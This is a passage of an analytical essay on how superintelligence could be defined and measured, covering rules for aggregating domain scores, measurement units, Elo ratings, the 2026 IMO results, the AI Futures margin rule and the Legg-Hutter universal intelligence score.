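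Long experience is harder to classify. Some of it is general, like a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse, and a system might acquire it from records of many patients. Other experience is specific to one place. A manager who has spent 20 years at a company knows which colleagues keep their promises, and no newcomer, however clever, can know that on the first day. If evaluators compare a newly installed system with that manager, they are partly measuring how long each has been there. Comparing the system with an equally new human manager would avoid this, but it would leave out an ability that employers value.

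Existing frameworks test only short stretches of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system remembers things across days, for example whether it can summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, by Przemyslaw Chojecki, requires a system to remember a project over at least 30 days to count as a "baby AGI".

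Some tasks depend on how other people regard whoever performs them. A judge's ruling settles a case because the judge holds an office, so an AI's ruling would not settle it even if it were better. Evaluators can test the reasoning alone by asking experts to compare rulings without knowing who wrote them. Hendrycks and colleagues handle social ability in roughly this way, by spreading it across other categories. Empathy falls under common sense, reading emotions in faces falls under describing images, and working out what other people believe counts for 2% of the total score. Their tests measure how well an AI understands people but not whether people trust it. That seems right for a measure of intelligence, although forecasting an AI's influence would require measuring both.

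### Why evaluators can't simply count tasks

Suppose evaluators score a system in five domains, where 1.0 means equal to the best human and 3.0 means three times as good. (Assume for now that such ratios make sense.)

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0 |
| Programming | 2.5 |
| Persuasion | 1.5 |
| Long projects | 1.1 |
| AI research | 0.6 |

The mean is 1.74, so the system is well above the best humans on average. It outperforms them in four of the five domains, so it fails both a definition that requires outperforming them in all domains and a rule based on its worst score.

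Now suppose someone divides mathematics into algebra, geometry and probability, and the system scores 3.0 in each. Most of the results change, even though the system is the same.

| Aggregation rule | Five domains | Seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Median | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Share won | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Worst score | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If "virtually all" means at least 85%, the system fails if there are five domains and passes if there are seven. No number of domains is naturally correct. Some universities have one mathematics department and others have several, and an examiner could split the subject into hundreds of topics.

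Splitting a strong domain does not raise the worst score, but merging a weak domain with a strong one can. If someone merges AI research with programming into a domain called "computing" and gives it the average of the two scores, 1.55, the list becomes 3.0, 1.55, 1.5 and 1.1. The system now beats the best humans in every domain and passes under "all", although it is still worse than them at AI research. A company that wants a favourable verdict could therefore split its system's strengths into more domains if the rule is an average, or merge its weaknesses into larger domains if the rule is the worst score.

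Researchers who compare AI systems ran into this problem years ago, because collections of tests contain many near-duplicates. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) treats redundancy as a central difficulty and proposes a method called Nash averaging. The method sets up a game in which one player chooses systems and an opponent chooses tasks, and it rates the systems by how they perform when both play optimally. Copying a task gives the opponent no new option, so the copy doesn't affect the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance and notes that it lets evaluators include as many tasks as they like without first removing duplicates.

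Nash averaging has drawbacks for a definition of superintelligence. It can be too severe, because with only the example system available, the opponent would choose AI research every time, and the result would be 0.6, as under the worst-score rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) rejects this kind of invariance because a method that ignores copies gives users no way to make one task count for more than another. Most people would want curing cancer to count for more than solving crosswords. The method also treats two tasks as copies only if every system does equally well on both, so one system that is good at algebra and bad at geometry would be enough for them to count as separate tasks again.

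A simpler remedy is to fix each domain's weight before dividing the domain into parts. If mathematics has a fifth of the weight, algebra, geometry and probability get a fifteenth each, and the mean stays at 1.74 however finely anyone divides them. This stops the manipulation, but somebody has to choose the domains and defend the weights.

### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use this approach to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points out of 100. The examples below show what they test and the scores they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

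| Domain | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
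| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

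GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a profile about as uneven as the scale allows. The scores cover only those two models and are not a reliable indication of what systems can do now.

The weights are harder to defend than the fixed list of domains. Within the ten domains, planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while avoiding made-up facts is worth 4. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

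Despite its long history, CHC theory doesn't remove the problem of splitting either, because researchers still have to decide which abilities to count separately. The list of sixteen abilities in *A minimal dynamical model* treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Averaging those two scores into one of nine equal domains would have raised GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. The change is small, and there is a good reason to separate the abilities, since a system can know a great deal and still learn nothing new from its users.

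Grading also depends on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supply a fixed set of questions, partly because companies can train models on known questions. They suggest rewording questions to detect such training. Graders can use the best tests available for each task, so two competent graders may give the same system different totals.

The ten-domain score would need changes to serve as a test of superintelligence. Its baseline is one well-educated adult, and it excludes specialised professional knowledge, so medicine, law and AI research are not separate domains. Each domain is worth at most 10 points, so the score has a ceiling, as Morris and colleagues' percentiles do. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence in a list of related terms but give no way to score it.

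The limit of 10 points per domain is useful in one respect, because a system can score 100% only by reaching the maximum in every domain. A requirement of 100% is therefore an "all" rule. With a limit of 1.0, the scores in the five-domain example become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.92. Splitting mathematics raises the mean to 0.94, but no amount of splitting can raise it to 1. If the requirement is below 100%, a strong domain can still make up for a weak one, as in an ordinary average.

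### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the total should be calculated differently. He objects that an average treats domains as interchangeable, so a higher score in mathematics can make up for missing memory.

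His alternative uses a family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen number p, other than zero,

Mₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the worst score. In the five-domain example, these four rules give 1.74, 1.49, 1.26 and 0.6. Only the last shows that the system does worse than the best humans in at least one domain.

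Fourati applied the formula to the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. His version of GPT-5's total is 58% rather than 57%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

The combined score averages the results for all values of p between −1 (the harmonic mean) and 1 (the ordinary mean). It is meant as a compromise, since the ordinary mean overrates uneven systems and the harmonic mean can stay near zero despite years of progress.

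The 16% figure depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten domains, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8%, with no change in GPT-5 itself. The combined score depends on the same choice. Replacing zeros this way also makes the first bit of progress in a weak domain look enormous. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The ordinary mean would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%.

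Fourati supports his combined score by comparing it with results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 has a combined score of 24% and an ordinary mean of 58%. Versions of the model scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the combined score. GPT-4's combined score of 7% is also close to its 6% on another hard test. This is weak support because it involves only two models, and because a test percentage depends on how hard the designers made the questions, so easier puzzles would have favoured the ordinary mean.

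The main disagreement is whether one ability can substitute for another. Fourati points out that human abilities depend on each other, and that weak working memory limits reasoning. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers finding partial substitutes in machines, using very long inputs in place of long-term memory and search tools in place of reliable recall. They call these "capability contortions" and consider them expensive and brittle, particularly for work that builds up over weeks. Evaluators can test how well a substitute works by giving the system a month-long project.

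That suggests treating scores for abilities differently from scores for finished work. If a system has weak memory but completes long projects well, its substitute for memory has worked, and the project score already reflects that. Similarly, if the task is AI research and the system scores 0.6, that score already includes any help from its skill at mathematics. Averaging in its 3.0 for mathematics would count that help twice. So there is a good case for looking at each result separately when a definition lists finished tasks.

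### A lead over experts in every task family

Chojecki's scale does this at its highest level. Its autonomous AI (AAI) levels run from AAI-0 for fixed automation to AAI-4 for full AGI, followed by AAI-5 for superintelligence. He named the scale after the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract.

The scale measures ten qualities: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, embodiment, the accuracy of stated probabilities, and economic output. It combines them into an index using a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any quality with a positive weight makes the index zero. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5, and the others 1. For software without a body, embodiment's weight is moved to planning, memory and tool use. Each quality's score is capped at a level that may be the performance of an expert team, so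 a high index alone can't establish superintelligence.

AAI-5 therefore adds a direct comparison with groups of experts. Evaluators sort the tasks into families, such as web tasks or software repairs, with at least five tasks in each. For each family they calculate a standardised margin:

m = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the AI and the experts, and n is the number of tasks in the family. The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the average difference might be off by chance. The system's margin must meet a published threshold, such as 2, in every family.

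The formula tests whether a lead is real, not whether it is large. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the AI leads by 0.02 on average, and s is 0.10. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 1, so the system fails. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.01 and the margin is 2, so the system passes with the same lead.

The result here also depends on how evaluators group the tasks. The system passes if those 100 tasks form one family, but if they are divided into four families of 25, with the same lead and spread in each, it fails all four. Splitting helped the system in the mathematics example, but it hurts here because the system is judged on only 25 tasks in each family.

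Requiring success in every family is also demanding when results are noisy. If the threshold is two standard errors, a system whose true lead is three standard errors in each of 20 families has about an 84% chance of passing any one of them, but only about a 3% chance of passing all 20, assuming the errors are independent. Evaluators could use far more tasks to shrink the errors, or allow a few failures. Chojecki is not entirely consistent about whether failures are allowed. He requires a sufficient margin in every family, then also lists coverage of at least 95%, which he calls a reminder. In his proof that a baby AGI will eventually reach AAI-5, given certain assumptions about its rate of improvement, he treats leads in 95% of families as enough.

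Beating the experts is only one of six conditions for AAI-5. The system must also:

- improve itself without slowing down in at least 80% of families, and without slowing much in the rest;
- score at least 0.9 for coordination and for the accuracy of its probabilities, and for embodiment if it has a body;
- score at least 0.9 for economic output under common price limits;
- find new tools or revise itself often enough, with records that let evaluators check the gains;
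- raise its overall index by two fixed steps above AAI-4.

A system that beat every expert group at every task but had stopped improving would therefore not be a superintelligence on this scale, although it would be one by Good's and Bostrom's definitions if its lead were large enough.

The scale also lets whoever assembles the tests choose the tasks. It has rules for a sound collection, including fixed scoring and varied conditions, but "every family" covers only the families the evaluators included. If they omit diplomacy, a system can reach AAI-5 without being able to negotiate. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so nobody yet knows how well the full set of conditions would work on a real system.

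### Should the target be speed of learning?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that fixed lists of tasks tied to human abilities are the wrong target, however well chosen. The possible skills are practically endless, so testing them one at a time would never finish, and humans have only a small and peculiar subset of them. People find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors needed to walk. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a modern program beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

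Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the human brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that trying to be good at everything wastes resources. A system that concentrates on protein structures should predict them better than one that must also fold laundry, unless the second contains its own protein specialist. This is a reasonable argument about how to build the best tool for a job, but a weaker objection to superintelligence, because most definitions require a system to beat humans, not every specialised machine. A general system that plays chess better than Carlsen but worse than the best chess program still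 surpasses the human baseline in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining specialists into larger systems, which could meet a broad definition if evaluators count each combination as one system.

Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. An advantage is that developers can't train a system in advance for a task that evaluators invent afterwards. A test of learning can also cover work that nobody had thought of when the definition was written, and it deals sensibly with the experienced manager, since it measures how quickly a newcomer would catch up.

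Measuring how quickly a system learns requires a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results, just as measuring performance does. Suppose system X learns a new board game in 2 hours and a new laboratory technique in 300, while system Y needs 40 hours for either. On a list of nine games and one technique, X averages about 32 hours and is faster than Y. On a list of five games and five techniques, X averages 151 hours and Y is much faster. François Chollet, whose definition Goldfeder and colleagues consider closest to theirs, acknowledges this dependence on the task list by defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills "over a scope of tasks".

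Goldfeder and colleagues describe the scope in more than one way. Their formal definition covers "any task humans can do", which is as strict as Good's wording and includes physical work. Their abstract covers anything "important" that humans can do, which again raises the question of whose interests count. For tasks outside the human range, they require "utility" but explicitly leave it undefined, noting that others have proposed economic value or social agreement. Including every computable task would avoid having to choose which ones count, but they reject that as infeasible. They also want to stop tying progress to human performance, but evaluators still need a human score to tell when an SAI has exceeded human performance.

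Whether a definition should rely on a list of tasks that humans do depends on its purpose. A laboratory looking for useful inventions has good reason to care about tasks that no person can do. Someone worried about people losing control to AI should care most about the tasks that currently give humans power, such as research, persuasion and organisation, which the list would include.

A practical test could combine the two approaches. Evaluators would publish the domains and their weights in advance, then draw new tasks from each domain and give the system a fixed period to learn them. The result could depend heavily on the length of that period. If the system in the five-domain example could raise its AI research score from 0.6 to 1.2 after six months of practice, it would fail if tested on its first day but pass if given a year to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues rank systems by speed but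 don't specify a minimum speed.

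## How much better is "far better", and in what units?

The five-domain example assumed that a score of 3.0 could mean "three times as good as the best human". For many abilities, no scale in use supports that comparison. Definitions of superintelligence require a large margin, which can't be measured without a unit.

### Ranks, distances and ratios

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. A runner who finishes second may be a tenth of a second or a full minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the point where water freezes. Ratio scales, such as those for time, length and money, also have a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

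An ordinal scale is enough to show that an AI is better than the best human, but showing that it is "far better" requires a scale with meaningful distances. Suppose judges rank three essays from worst to best, one by a typical writer, one by the best writer and one by an AI, and number them 1, 2 and 3. Numbering them 1, 2 and 100 would record the same ranking but make the AI look far ahead.

The usual measures of performance differ in what they can show once a system has passed every human.

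| Measure | What a difference means | Above the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | More people overtaken | Stops at 100 |
| Test score | More questions right | Stops at full marks |
| Elo rating | A larger expected share of points against an opponent | Continues while the weaker side still takes some points |
| Standardised difference | A gap measured against the spread of human scores | Continues if the underlying score does |
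| Time to complete | The same work done sooner | Continues, but only for tasks that people can finish |
| Cost | The same work done for less | Continues, but changes with prices |

Percentiles distort differences in skill even among humans. If a skill follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes an improvement of about 0.25 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are). Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th takes about 0.76, three times as much, for a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

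Test scores have a similar problem, because the distance between two scores depends on the questions. A system leads its rival by ten points whether it answers ten more easy questions or ten more very hard ones.

A standardised difference divides a gap by the standard deviation of human scores, so it depends on which people are in the comparison group. A 30-point lead is two standard deviations if the group's scores have a standard deviation of 15, and six if it is 5. The margin in Chojecki's scale divides by the standard error instead, so it measures confidence in a lead. Standardised differences are also harder to interpret far above the human range. If scores followed a perfect bell curve, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. A machine at 12 may well be far ahead, but nobody scores close enough to it to show what the extra distance means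 in practice.

### When nobody can score higher

Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, have a best possible result, which leaves no room for a large lead. Arbital adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent. That would produce a lead, but it would also change the task from choosing squares to influencing a person.

Exams have a ceiling too, though examiners can raise it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for people under 20, has six problems worth a total of 42 points. In July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants in Shanghai got full marks (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*). One of the seven was 16 (Mathematical Association of America, *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO*, 2026).

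Huawei said that its system, Celia, had also scored 42, and Xiaohongshu, which competed under its English name RedNote, said the same of its dots-note-3.0. A system with 42 points beats 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9%, and ties with the other seven. It therefore doesn't "outperform 100% of humans", as Morris and colleagues' top level requires, and no system could have done so on this exam. A machine slightly better than those seven teenagers and one vastly better than every living mathematician would both get 42 points.

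The evidence that the two scores are official comes mainly from the companies. Xiaohongshu told reporters that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and had allowed no human intervention. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports the result without qualification. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that the organisers graded both companies' solutions, but attributes this to unnamed analysts. In 2025, by contrast, Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that Google DeepMind had earned 35 points (Dawn, 2025). A similar statement about the 2026 scores would settle whether they are official. Without one, the claims are plausible, and better supported for Xiaohongshu than for Huawei, but not independently confirmed.

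Xiaohongshu's claim is also narrower than most headlines suggested. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, points out that the company attributes the score to a branch of its model inside software built to generate proofs repeatedly and use tools to check and improve them. The model it released in August is a different version, without that software.

Four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, got 42 points in a separate test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. These scores are weaker evidence than official ones, especially for Anthropic's own system.

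Even if all six scores are right, the contest shows only that the systems are at least level with its best contestants. It doesn't compare them with professional mathematicians, who can't enter, and the score doesn't record how much computing each system used. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that in 2025 the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the AI systems had needed or whether people had helped them. Harder problems would make it possible to measure stronger performance, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. The same difficulty affects the rise from 35 points in 2025 to 42 in 2026, since the two years had different problems.

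### What an Elo rating can show

Competitive games avoid some of this trouble because the opponents get harder as the players improve. Elo ratings, which chess organisations use, turn results between players into numbers. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

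| Rating lead | Expected share of points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

In the Elo system, every extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten, so a player with an 800-point lead is expected to score about 100 game points for every one the opponent scores. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, which is why a player rated 3,000 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,500.

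The Elo scale has no upper limit in principle, but large leads are hard to measure. If an AI wins all 100 games against the best human, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the human's expected score is at most about 3%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 600 Elo points. Establishing a lead of 800 would take about 300 straight wins. A lead of 1,200 would take about 3,000, and few grandmasters would agree to play that many games.

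Subtracting a chess player's rating from an engine's doesn't reliably measure the gap between them. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, and some lists of chess engines rate the best ones above 3,500. But the engines on those lists earned their ratings against other engines, on particular hardware and with particular time limits, while Carlsen earned his against people. Adding 200 points to every engine on a list would not change how well the list predicts games between them. Only games between humans and engines can show how far apart the two groups are, and top players have rarely faced top engines on equal terms since the mid-2000s.

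Evaluators could link the groups through intermediate players, such as engines weak enough to sometimes lose to people. If A takes 91% of the points from B, and B takes 91% from C, the formula predicts that A will take 99% from C. That prediction assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. It can fail if C's style troubles A, and small errors can add up over a long chain of comparisons.

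Chess probably also has a ceiling, since most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If a flawless engine plays a grandmaster who draws one game in ten and loses the rest, the engine scores 95%, a lead of about 510 Elo points. It can't increase that lead against this opponent because it already plays perfectly. An Elo lead therefore depends on how many mistakes the game allows the weaker player to make, as well as on how good the stronger player is.

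### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, is unusual in giving a number for the margin. An ASI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and its lead over the best human in those jobs must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The definition assumes that the AI arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

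Let M be the median professional's score, B the best human's and A the AI's. On an ordinary scale, where people compare scores by subtracting them, the rule is

A − B = 2 × (B − M).

If the median professional scores 100 and the best human 150, the gap between them is 50. The AI needs to lead the best human by 100, so the threshold is 250.

On a ratio scale, comparing scores by division can make more sense. The best human is 1.5 times as good as the median professional. Doubling that gap means applying the factor of 1.5 twice, so the threshold is 150 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 337.5. A system that scores 300 is a superintelligence by the first calculation but not by the second.

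Changing the unit can make the rule impossible to satisfy. Suppose the scores are solving times, and the median professional takes 60 minutes while the best human takes 40. If evaluators subtract the times, the gap is 20 minutes, and the AI must beat the best human by twice that, or 40 minutes, which would mean solving the problem in no time at all. If they divide the times, the best human is 1.5 times as fast as the median professional, and the AI must be 1.5², or 2.25, times as fast as the best human, which gives it about 18 minutes.

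A footnote explains how the AI Futures Project means to measure the gap. It describes the method for a narrower milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, and the definition of ASI refers back to it:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the human group, for instance from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile among them.
3. Convert the percentile into standard deviations above the median, using a bell curve. The 50th percentile becomes 0, the 84th about 1 and the 99.9th about 3.1.
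4. Apply the rule to those numbers.

This is an ingenious way to avoid choosing a unit. It measures an ability by how rare it would be among people, and stretching a scale doesn't change anyone's percentile. If the best human is one in 1,000, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, an ASI must be three times as far above it, at about 9.3. Only about one person in 100 quintillion would be that good, and 100 quintillion is more than ten billion times the Earth's population.

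The choice between 250 and 337.5 then depends on how human ability is distributed. The threshold in the example is 250 if scores follow a bell curve, and 337.5 if their logarithms do, which gives a longer tail of very high scores. Evaluators would struggle to tell from ordinary data which case holds. With the median at 100 and the one-in-1,000 performer at 150, someone at the 84th percentile would score about 116 in the first case and 114 in the second, a difference of two points, while the thresholds differ by 87.5.

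The method also has trouble with abilities that lie outside human biology. Perhaps no human brain, on any number of Earths, could read a novel in one second, or even in two. If so, an AI that took one second and an AI that took two would both be above every imaginary person, and the bell curve would put both infinitely far ahead. On such tasks the method can't measure the size of the lead. Percentiles have the same problem, but it starts at a lower level of performance.

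The threshold also depends on the human group. If everyone in a profession is about equally good, the best is barely ahead of the median, so the AI needs only a small lead over the best. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI shifted opinions by 13.9 points on average, and the best individual human by an estimated 9.9. Using the professional canvassers' average of 6.9 to stand in for the median professional puts the threshold at 15.9 on an ordinary scale, and the AI falls short. Using the elite debaters' 8.3 instead lowers the threshold to 13.1, and the AI passes.

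To keep the requirement from varying with the size and quality of each profession, the AI Futures Project defines its "median professional" as the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained professionally for the task. This adds a second imaginary population. The rule makes clear how large a lead "far better" implies, but nobody could apply it to a real system without guessing at the shape of the far tail of the distribution.

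### Do faster, cheaper or more numerous copies count?

Time and money have a true zero, so claims such as "ten times faster" are easy to interpret. Both measures are also informative above the human range, since two systems that get full marks on the same exam may differ greatly in how long they take. But comparing times requires both sides to reach the same quality, and it fails on problems that people can't solve. METR's time horizon, which rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, has the same limit.

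Cost is less stable. Suppose an AI writes a market report for $5 and a consultant charges $500. If the price of computing halves, the AI goes from 100 times cheaper than the consultant to 200 times cheaper, although its abilities haven't changed. A rise in consultants' fees would have a similar effect. The ratio is useful for deciding whether to hire the consultant, but it is a poor measure of intelligence.

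Copies can turn into quality under some conditions. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and it is easy to recognise a correct answer. Then n attempts succeed with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 63% for 100 copies and over 99% for 500. If the chance on each attempt is zero, a million copies do no better than one. If nobody can recognise the right answer, the few good answers the copies produce can't be separated from the many wrong ones. Xiaohongshu's olympiad software relied on this kind of checking, as it repeatedly generated proofs and tested them.

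Copies also interfere with each other. In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the number of parallel coders gives a speedup of roughly the square root of that multiple, so a hundred times as many coders are worth about as much as the same coders working ten times faster.

The group used to require a "superhuman AI researcher" to match a project's best researchers sped up by a factor of 30, with 30 times as many of them. This could have excluded an AI with better judgement than any human researcher just because it was expensive to run. Under the newer definition, the AI only has to match the productivity of the best researchers, using no more than 1% of the company's computing power. The definition also separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

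Whether speed, price and numbers should count depends on what the comparison is for, as in the persuasion experiments. To count them, evaluators can give both sides the same budget and deadline, such as $10,000 and one week. A faster or cheaper system can then make more attempts, but its score improves only if the extra attempts improve the work. To leave these factors out, evaluators should give each side the same number of attempts and enough time that speed doesn't decide the outcome.

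## Can one universal score of intelligence replace these choices?

People can disagree about which tasks, weights and units to use, so some researchers have looked for a single score that avoids these choices. Of the two main approaches, the mathematical one averages performance over every task that a computer could set, and the statistical one estimates a single general ability from the results of many tests.

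The mathematical approach comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a scale that would work for people, dogs and software, and IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned each part of it into mathematics.

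### Building the Legg-Hutter score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards replace instructions because many agents can't understand language. People train dogs in much the same way.

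In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess "one", which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The value V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

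Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite and means they don't need a separate rule for how much later rewards count.

Legg and Hutter then include every such environment that a computer program can describe. This covers coin games, chess and, if the laws of physics are computable, realistic worlds with people in them. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

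The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of −K, so each extra bit of K halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is a number's position in the series, also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, and an agent that expects simple patterns will also do well on a score that gives simple environments the most weight.

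The Legg-Hutter score adds up the weighted values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all the environments μ

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would do, and suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

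The score fixes three of the six items that a definition of superintelligence needs: the tasks, the measure and the aggregation rule. It doesn't fix a human baseline or a margin. It also ignores speed, because the environment waits for the agent's next action. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain.

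### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each one a probability, which is higher for simpler environments and for those that predicted its observations well.
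3. It works out how much total reward each available action would lead to, averaged over all those environments and assuming that it keeps choosing well afterwards.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

AIXI has the best average score, but it doesn't get the best score in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who hands over a $10 note whenever the player says "yes", but shoots the player for saying "yes" in the 13th round. A clever player would have learned to say "yes" by then and die, while a less clever player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

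No computer can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which, so a program that has produced nothing so far can't always be ruled out. Both the score and AIXI depend on K, so neither is computable. Even if K were known, AIXI would have to consider far too many possible futures.

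Researchers can still approximate the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the score "only asymptotically computable" and propose a practical test based on it. The basic idea, which Legg and Hutter suggested earlier, is to generate random programs, use them as environments and see how well the agent does in them.

Legg and Hutter also argue that a good definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite number of checks could prove that a sequence has none. This fairly answers the complaint that nobody can calculate the score. It helps less with K's dependence on the programming language, which is a problem in the definition itself.

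### How the programming language changes the ranking

A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another language may need thousands. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents, X and Y. One language describes A in 1 bit, B in 2 and C in 3, and another describes A in 3 bits, B in 2 and C in 1.

| Environment | X earns | Y earns | Weight in first language | Weight in reversed language |
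|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
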